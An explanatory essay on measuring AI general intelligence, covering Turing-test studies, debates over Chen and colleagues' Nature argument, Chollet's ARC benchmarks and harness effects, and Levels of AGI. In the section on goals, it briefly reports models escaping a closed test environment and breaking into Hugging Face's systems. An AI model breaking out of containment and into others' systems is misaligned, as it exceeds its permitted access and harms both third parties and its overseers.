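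Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. The organisers of a 2014 contest treated this prediction as a pass mark, which Turing had not intended. They announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed by convincing a third of the judges that it was human.

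### How GPT-4.5 passed

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much more careful version. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. The AI systems waited before each reply, as if they were typing. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

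They tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, played with and without a persona. Without it, their main instruction was to convince the interrogator that they were human. With it, they also had to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang, rarely wrote more than a few words and didn't know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system as the human:

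| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, because interrogators would have to guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, which means that interrogators could often tell it from a person but were wrong about which was which. The model matched their idea of a human better than the real people did. Even without the persona, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 64 per cent of the time, which fulfilled Turing's prediction about 25 years late.

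The effect of the persona shows why the game is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities with and without the persona, but its score doubled when its instructions told it, among other things, to seem less knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were especially likely to be right. They conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not test intelligence directly.

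The interrogators were also free to ask about anything, but they made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most accurate interrogators said something strange or used known tricks for making a model ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, since the model had to seem more human than a real person each time. But this shows only that GPT-4.5 was very good at posing as a stranger in a short chat. Several hours of questions from experts would reveal much more about the range of its abilities.

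### The argument from equal evidence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, begin with Turing's game but rely on a much wider range of evidence. Their argument, published in *Nature* in February 2026, has roughly these steps:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do, without examining their brains.
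3. The same behaviour should count as equally good evidence in a machine.
4. Current language models behave in this way across many subjects.
5. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and thought it unfair to require the third because so few people reach it. Nine months later, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with an expert's guidance, which is arguably a discovery of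 that kind.

They also reject several conditions that critics place on machines. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes, and it doesn't require mastery of every subject, since nobody has that. It also doesn't require abilities that only some creatures have. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently, but nobody thinks people lack general intelligence because they can't do the same.

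### Without the assumption about people

Chen and colleagues do not argue for the first step. In a passage that Easwaran quotes, they "assume, as we think Turing would have done, that humans have general intelligence". They call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". LeCun had defended that view in public less than two months earlier, which makes the description odd. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have made the assumption.

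The conclusion depends on the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". If people had no general intelligence, the same statement would be true of a pocket calculator, and we would learn nothing about language models from it. The argument would still support the claim that models perform as well as educated people on a long list of difficult tasks, which is important but does not show that they have general intelligence.

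A weaker assumption, that general intelligence only requires breadth across many domains, would partly support the same inference. Researchers could then check a model's range directly. A model that can write software, explain a contract and solve olympiad problems would have some general intelligence in this sense, regardless of one's view of human intelligence.

It is harder to say whether the model's intelligence is human-level. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so a model can be human-level in one sense but not another. Chen and colleagues can reply that individual people also have different strengths, but nearly all adults share certain abilities, such as finding their way around a kitchen, and a model that excels at an olympiad may lack one of these.

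### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass Turing's test without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of a certain length in which one side always replies sensibly. After each message, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next reply. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but the machine only looks them up.

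Nobody could build this machine. If an interrogator could choose from a million sensible messages at each turn, the table would need 10^24 entries for conversations with four such messages. Conversations with twenty would require 10^120 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough lookup table could do any task that involves only typing. He thinks the table's impossible size is irrelevant, because the example only needs to show that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

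A lookup table of stored replies shows that human-like performance does not guarantee intelligence, but performance can still be evidence of it, just as a wet pavement is good evidence of rain even though someone could have used a hose. Because such a table is impossible to build, a real machine that talks sensibly for hours must be working out many of its replies. The table would also contain only answers that its programmers already had, so it could not include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until someone had found one.

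Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Some critics make the milder claim that language models can interpolate but not extrapolate, meaning that they can fill gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replies that this distinction breaks down when the data have very many dimensions, because almost every new input then lies beyond the training examples.

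If researchers measure the height of 100 randomly chosen adults, another adult's height will fall between the shortest and the tallest about 98 per cent of the time. If they take 100 unrelated measurements of each person, the other adult will be within the range on all of them only about 14 per cent of the time. With 1,000 measurements, the chance is about two in a billion. A text also has many features, so nearly every new question requires extrapolation in some respect. Calling a model an interpolator therefore does little to identify the questions it can't answer.

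### Knowing how an answer was produced

Maudlin also rejects the claim that the same behaviour is equally good evidence in a person and a machine. He compares the situation to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Likewise, he thinks it is reasonable, not biased, to consider that engineers built a language model to produce human-like text.

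This is right as a general point about evidence, which can be expressed as a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(behaviour if the ability is present) / P(behaviour if the ability is absent)

Suppose 90 per cent of people who understand the law pass an exam, compared with only 1 per cent of those who don't. Someone who understands the law is then 90 times as likely to pass as someone who doesn't. But if the answers have leaked, perhaps 60 per cent of those who don't understand the law will pass too, and the ratio falls to 1.5, which makes a pass almost worthless as evidence of understanding.

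Using several tests helps if they could mislead for different reasons. Two independent tests with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100. If leaked answers would explain success on both, the second test adds little. In a later revision of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that the tiers can establish general intelligence only if each test measures what Chen and colleagues think it does. They also note that a model may score high or low depending on what it encountered in training.

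The objection is weaker when a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. However, Maudlin told another commenter that no performance would be enough on its own. In his view, intelligence means producing the right behaviour in a way appropriately similar to how people produce it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu are also interested in how minds work, but they distinguish human-like systems, which think in the way people do, from human-level systems, which think as well as people do. They point out that a system can be either without the other. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, a machine can have it without being human-like.

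A machine's methods still matter because they help to predict what else it can do. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The people and the models often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people frequently became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models usually remained confident. Anyone who saw only the shared verdicts would have expected the models to be as cautious as the people.

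Quattrociocchi and colleagues, like Roitblat, conclude that similar behaviour can come from different processes. But they found this difference by looking at more behaviour, so their experiment supports using varied tests more than it supports giving up on behavioural evidence.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models can't be compared as two black boxes because only the human mind is one. Engineers know that a language model works by predicting words, and Vannacci considers this enough to explain its behaviour. On this view, to establish that a model has general intelligence, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the model does.

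This standard would be very hard for any physical system to meet. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail the standard too, although their abilities would not have changed. Knowing that a model predicts words also doesn't explain how it finds the right ones. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* article with Chen, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin considers arguments like Vannacci's often too quick, since the same system can be described at several levels. For example, programmers could explain every step Deep Blue took, and it was still true that the computer attacked Kasparov's king.

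### Bodies and independent goals

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues treat the body. They define general intelligence in terms of the tasks people can do. But when critics say that some of those tasks involve movement or contact with the physical world, Chen and colleagues call requiring a body anthropocentric. Story replies that their own definition was already anthropocentric.

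Chen and colleagues defend their position by arguing that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and whose intelligence was not in doubt. These examples show that someone can be highly intelligent without being able to move much, but not that an alien on the radio could do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, adds that Hawking was never disembodied, and that a body might matter because it lets a mind learn from the results of its actions.

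Chen and colleagues could avoid the inconsistency by dropping human tasks from the definition. A model that can't tie shoelaces could then still be general, just as a person who can't control eight arms could. But they would need another way to decide which abilities matter, and could no longer establish generality just by comparing models with people. If they keep human tasks in the definition, they have to explain why planning a legal argument counts as cognitive and planning a route across a crowded room doesn't.

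Other critics say that language models lack general intelligence because they have no goals of their own. Conner thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues list the lack of persistent goals among the models' main shortcomings. Chen and colleagues accept that models usually act only when a user gives them a task. They reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

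The reply works for final goals, because an accountant who does nothing until a client calls is no worse at accounting. But solving a long problem also requires intermediate goals, such as finding a missing receipt before filling in a tax return. If a user has to supply all of these goals, some of the intelligence belongs to the user. Models increasingly set intermediate goals without help, but they may also pursue ones that nobody wanted. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

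### Anthropofabulation

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human performance. The term combines anthropocentrism with confabulation, which means unknowingly making up a false account of oneself. Buckner was writing about animal research, where a sceptic might say that a chimpanzee does not understand what another chimpanzee can see, because it could be relying on a simple cue such as the direction of the other's head. This comparison with humans is unfair if people often rely on the same cue and the sceptic assumes that they don't.

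Buckner later applied the idea to AI, arguing that if failing the abstract version of Wason's card problem proved that a model couldn't reason, it would prove the same of most adults, who also fail it. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, can't rule out general intelligence, because people also have false memories and state them confidently.

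However, a person and a language model can make the same number of mistakes without being equally reliable. One commenter on Daily Nous suggests that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their answers might be weak, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. If so, the professor has a useful ability that the model lacks, and saying so does not exaggerate what people can do.

The opposite error is to set the human standard too low. A contributor to Leiter Reports complains that Chen and colleagues do not require models to match specialists in every field because no person could, even though models have far more memory and data than anyone. Measuring how real people perform under stated conditions would guard against both errors.

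### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected everyone to agree on the moment it arrived, but this had not happened.

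Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious, writing on X three days after the release that "AGI has arrived". He had said so twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. One occasion was a podcast in March, when the host, Lex Fridman, proposed defining AGI as an AI able to build a technology company worth $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang said this was already possible and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Very few people could pass this test, and an AI might pass it without many of the abilities that most people have.

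The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. Huang therefore has a reason to promote Astra, but, as The Next Web accepts, this does not make his claim false.

The critic Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the idea of matching a well-educated adult concrete. Many adults can do some of the tasks, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours, but hardly any can write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which is also on the list. Marcus and Brundage proposed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. That is reasonable,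 but a machine could fail the harder tasks and still match an ordinary educated adult.

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had stated a definition or test, although The Next Web thinks Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter. The comparison had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. Like Vannacci's standard, the Lovelace test depends on what the designers know, so a machine could stop passing it once they understood the machine better.

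Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, which Steve Wozniak proposed as a test for robots. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warned that even a perfect score should not count as proof of AGI.

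If AGI only requires solving problems in many domains, models before Astra had already achieved it. If it requires doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, the evidence available in September 2026 was not enough to show that Astra had achieved it, because so much of that evidence came from tasks done on a computer.

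## Measuring how fast a system learns

Most of the tests described so far measure what a machine can already do, and developers can often raise its score by giving it more practice. Some researchers would rather measure how quickly a machine learns something new. They still compare machines with people, but by how much practice each needs to reach a given level.

### How developers can buy skill

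Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in the necessary knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by letting it practise without limit. Neither makes the system better at handling something new.

Chollet illustrates this with a simple program that stores situations along with good responses to them. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With enough examples it could play any video game well, although it can only match situations by similarity.

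OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. The program could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

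A person's skill is better evidence of intelligence than a program's, because the person had to learn it, while the program may have got it from its programmers. In that case, Chollet credits the programmers and considers the finished program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. He accepts that a test of skill is appropriate when the skill is all anyone wants.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

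Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Its intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks. The full formula is:

I = average over all tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], summed over every course of training C that brings the system to the required skill

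- θ is the required level of skill, and ω is the value of reaching it.
- p(C) is the probability that the system gets that course of training.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, or the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from whatever worked in training.
- P is the share of the solution that the system has at the start.
- E is the new and relevant information that the system receives in training, relative to the size of the solution.

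Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain board game well is 1,000 bits long. Anna and Ben both start with general knowledge that supplies 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Each round of the game offers another 100 bits of useful information, or 0.1. Anna absorbs it all and plays well after three rounds. By then she has received half of the solution and worked out the other half herself, so GD is 0.5. Ben misses most of what each round could teach him, and needs 23 rounds to play equally well. If θ, ω and p(C) are all 1, their scores are:

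Anna: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1

Ben: 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2

A test of skill would rank them equally, but Anna scores five times as high on Chollet's measure. A program with the whole strategy written into it would score zero however well it played, because it would have nothing left to work out.

Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, this measure relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It also depends on a judgement about which tasks matter, which Chollet acknowledges is subjective. Because built-in knowledge is hard to measure, he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

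### Why Chollet still compares machines with people

Chollet thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited sense as human physical fitness. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the African savanna, but people can also climb Everest, swim the Channel and play basketball. They still can't survive unaided in most of the universe, such as on Venus. He believes the mind can likewise solve problems far beyond those it evolved to solve, but only a small part of all conceivable problems.

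Some of his evidence comes from route-finding. People are very good at finding the shortest round trip through a small number of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest trip instead, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point not yet visited. This is stronger evidence of specialisation than Moravec's paradox, because the two problems look almost the same and only the first resembles something people's ancestors had to do. But the result shows only how people perform without training, and people could learn the farthest-point rule in a minute.

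Despite these limits, Chollet calls a human frame of reference "necessary". He argues that intelligence can only be measured over some range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. The first claim is convincing, since even Legg and Hutter had to decide which environments count most. The second is weaker, because researchers could generate strange games at random and measure how fast machines learn them, without asking whether people could. They would then have to explain why the result matters.

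A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. Chollet uses the theory of core knowledge, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, which holds that people are born with a few basic assumptions about the world:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
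- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has basic properties such as distance, direction, inside and outside.

Chollet's tests assume this knowledge and avoid anything people have to learn, such as words, arrows or the rules of chess. He acknowledges that psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's first test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains a red obstacle and the start of a diagonal line. In the second, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help.

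By 2019, at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle in the first ARC test, while no existing machine-learning method seemed able to make much progress on it. ARC-AGI-2 introduced harder puzzles in 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as scoring 98.5 per cent on the first test and 95.8 per cent on the second.

Some of this progress may reflect skill gained through extensive training, which Chollet wanted to exclude. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the model saw grids of plain numbers. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test, so the model had probably seen ARC puzzles in training. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar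 puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones, in which case its score partly reflects practice rather than how fast it learns.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the aim of the game. In one game, the player has to discover by trying that clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

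The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing such games, gives the formula in the official scoring software:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions / AI actions)²)

A machine that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the score for a complete game can't exceed 100 per cent. Only actions that affect the game count, so a machine can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

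To set the baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had about 20 minutes for each game and could attempt it only once. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did.

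The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. Suppose four of the ten people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40, and the four score 115, 115, 100 and 44 per cent. The other six score zero, so the average for all ten is about 37 per cent. A machine that scores 100 per cent matches a typical successful player and does much better than the average person who tried.

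### The rise in scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Eight months later the test was nearly saturated:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

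The standard-setup scores for November come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the setup, but the score is too high to have come from the standard setup.

The setup, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard setup and an adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already reported that such changes had a large effect on an earlier model's scores.

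The adapted setup gave Astra a better memory, not advice on how to play, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between the two setups as a reason to distrust the higher score. At its lowest reasoning settings, Astra scored at most 35.2 per cent with the standard setup and at least 96.7 per cent with the adapted one. More reasoning generally raised scores with the standard setup but made little difference with the adapted one. This suggests that Astra could work out the games but, with the standard setup, often forgot what it had worked out.

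A setup designed for particular games can raise a system's score on one game without raising it on another. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one game without help and 97.1 per cent with a setup from researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored zero with or without that setup. The researchers had developed their setup using a few of the public games, so the 97.1 per cent partly reflects their own intelligence.

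The standard setup is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapted setup for showing what a model can do with the memory features its developer intended it to use. The adapted setup is also closer to the conditions for people, who remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Someone who forgot everything after each move and had to rely on written notes would probably do much worse too. The choice of setup also affects which model comes first, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard setup but trails it with the adapted one.

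Developers can also give models files to use as memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that writes down the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The system used an openly available model, without internet access or training on the test games, and scored 75.56 per cent on a competition's public leaderboard. However, Frieder built the system for ARC and attributes its success to many separate design choices, so the score measures more than the model's own ability to learn.

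### What a perfect score leaves open

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and called the result a major milestone. It still warned that saturating the test is not "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also praised the result but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

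The games also test learning only over short periods. People's successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a machine could learn a trade over several months. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, which covers far more than working out the rules of a small game.

More fundamentally, the score measures only part of Chollet's formula. It counts a machine's experience inside the game, but not its built-in knowledge or earlier training. The foundation tries to limit the advantage of training by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones. This makes the test harder to practise for, but it doesn't measure how much useful knowledge a model brings. Astra learned these games in fewer actions than people did, but that doesn't show it is more intelligent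 by Chollet's definition.

The score also does not include cost. The run in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they solved.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Chollet that the speed of learning matters more than a list of skills, but they object to calling this general intelligence and to measuring it against people. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a better goal. A system has SAI if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They propose measuring SAI by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

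They give several reasons for dropping the human standard. A system that learns by playing against itself or exploring a simulation can surpass people without imitating them, so human performance may be a poor guide to how capable it can become. Tests based on people also leave out valuable tasks that nobody can do. AI might be most useful where human judgement is unreliable, as in statistics with many variables. The number of possible skills is also effectively unlimited, so nobody could finish testing them one by one.

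These are good reasons not to treat human performance as a ceiling. But SAI still uses it as a threshold for "any task humans can do", although elsewhere Goldfeder and colleagues limit it to important tasks. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but testing their own definition would too.

They also don't define utility, which determines which tasks outside the human range count. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions and leave the choice to others. Suppose one machine can learn to design new drugs and another can learn to interpret whale calls, and that neither can learn the other's task. The first machine probably ranks higher if utility means market value, but marine biologists might prefer the second. Chollet's values and Legg and Hutter's weights require a similar judgement, so replacing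 generality with usefulness doesn't remove the need for one.

A measure of speed is also incomplete unless it specifies a unit and a target. The program that taught itself Slay the Spire learned quickly if one counts days, but extremely slowly if one counts games. The target matters because someone can learn to play chess badly in an afternoon. Chollet therefore requires every system to reach the same level of skill. Goldfeder and colleagues' definition implies a target of doing better than people.

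What remains of SAI is still a coherent goal, which is to build a system that can turn itself into a specialist in whatever field people need, without being expert in all of them at once. This goal closely resembles a claim that Goldfeder and colleagues reject, that human intelligence is general because one person can become a surgeon and another a plumber.

### The sample-efficiency objection

Sample efficiency is the ability to learn something from few examples. Critics argue that language models have very little of it, since models such as GPT-3 need far more language than children do. On this view, the models' wide range of skills comes from a huge amount of experience instead of an intelligent way of learning.

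Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, considers sample efficiency the most important problem in AI. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 after training from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. Large language models now score above 98 per cent, but they were trained on vastly more data, so the small model might still be the more efficient learner. Vakde says ARC remains unsolved as a test of data efficiency, excluding language models and systems that rely on large amounts of artificial data or human design.

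One reply is that slow learning doesn't lower the skill a system eventually reaches. A surgeon who needed 15 years of training may operate as well as one who needed ten, and the difference matters little to the patient. Developers also need to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as they like. For someone who wants a task done, the amount of training matters mainly because it costs money.

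The reply fails when data is scarce. If a system needs 10,000 cases to learn to recognise a disease and doctors have recorded only 200, it will never recognise the disease well. A person who can learn from 50 cases will do better, even if the system would outperform them with unlimited data. Sample efficiency therefore affects which skills a system can acquire as well as how long it takes. It matters most for rare events, new problems and tasks where practice is dangerous.

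Another problem with the objection is that a language model can learn quickly in use even though its training was slow. Once trained, it can learn from the examples and results it sees while working, without further training. GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people needed. The amount of data used to train a model is therefore not enough to establish how quickly the finished model learns.

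The ARC Prize Foundation argued in 2026 that models reason well only where they have plenty of knowledge and developers can check their answers automatically, whereas human reasoning is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". This overstates the difference. People in the Wason experiments reasoned much better about underage drinkers than about letters and numbers, so human reasoning also depends on the subject. And Astra later did very well at games that were designed to be unfamiliar, although the games' results were easy to check.

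### Whether evolution counts as training

Defenders of language models can also argue that the comparison with children is unfair. A child starts with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts with random parameters. If evolution counts as training, a child has had far more training than a few years of childhood.

Chollet's formula treats whatever evolution supplied as built-in knowledge, which lowers the score just as experience does. But he doubts there is much of it, because natural selection can pass on only information that affects survival or reproduction and stays true for many generations. Much core knowledge is also very old, and other primates share it, so he doesn't expect people to be born with much specifically human knowledge.

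A rough calculation supports him. The human genome has about three billion letters, each storing at most two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. At six bytes a word, the half a trillion words in GPT-3's training data come to about three million megabytes, or 4,000 times as much. Even if the whole genome described the brain, a newborn would inherit far less information than the model received.

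The size of the genome doesn't measure how much trial and error produced it. Natural selection tested variations over the lives of countless animals, and nearly all of what happened in those lives left no trace in the genome. Human learning looks very efficient if only the information that survived is counted, but extremely wasteful if every ancestor's experience is included. Evolution also contributed to language models, since people wrote most of the text that the models learned from.

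The answer also depends on when one starts counting:

| Start of the count | Built-in knowledge | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Birth, or the first day of training | What evolution or the designers supplied | Everything learned since |
| The beginning of the test | All of that, plus everything learned before the test | What happens during the test |

Comparisons of learning speed depend on when we start counting experience. A child learns language from far less data than a model does, counting from birth. Astra learns most levels of ARC-AGI-3 from less experience than a typical successful player, counting from the beginning of the test. A scientist looking for better ways to train machines has reason to count from birth, because the child shows that much more efficient learning is possible. An employer who needs someone to learn a new job next week can count from the start of the test, because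 it matters little to the employer how the applicant became a fast learner.

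## Scoring machines against a human population

Speed of learning is one of many abilities that a machine might share with people. Some researchers measure a range of abilities separately and compare each result with the scores of a group of people. They use the human scores mainly as a scale, but they also set levels on it that a machine would have to reach to count as AGI.

### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated AI systems separately for how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Their scheme, Levels of AGI, defines most levels by percentiles. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 per cent of the comparison group.

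| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
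| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the best language models wrote short essays at the Competent level but were only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They thought Competent AGI came closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

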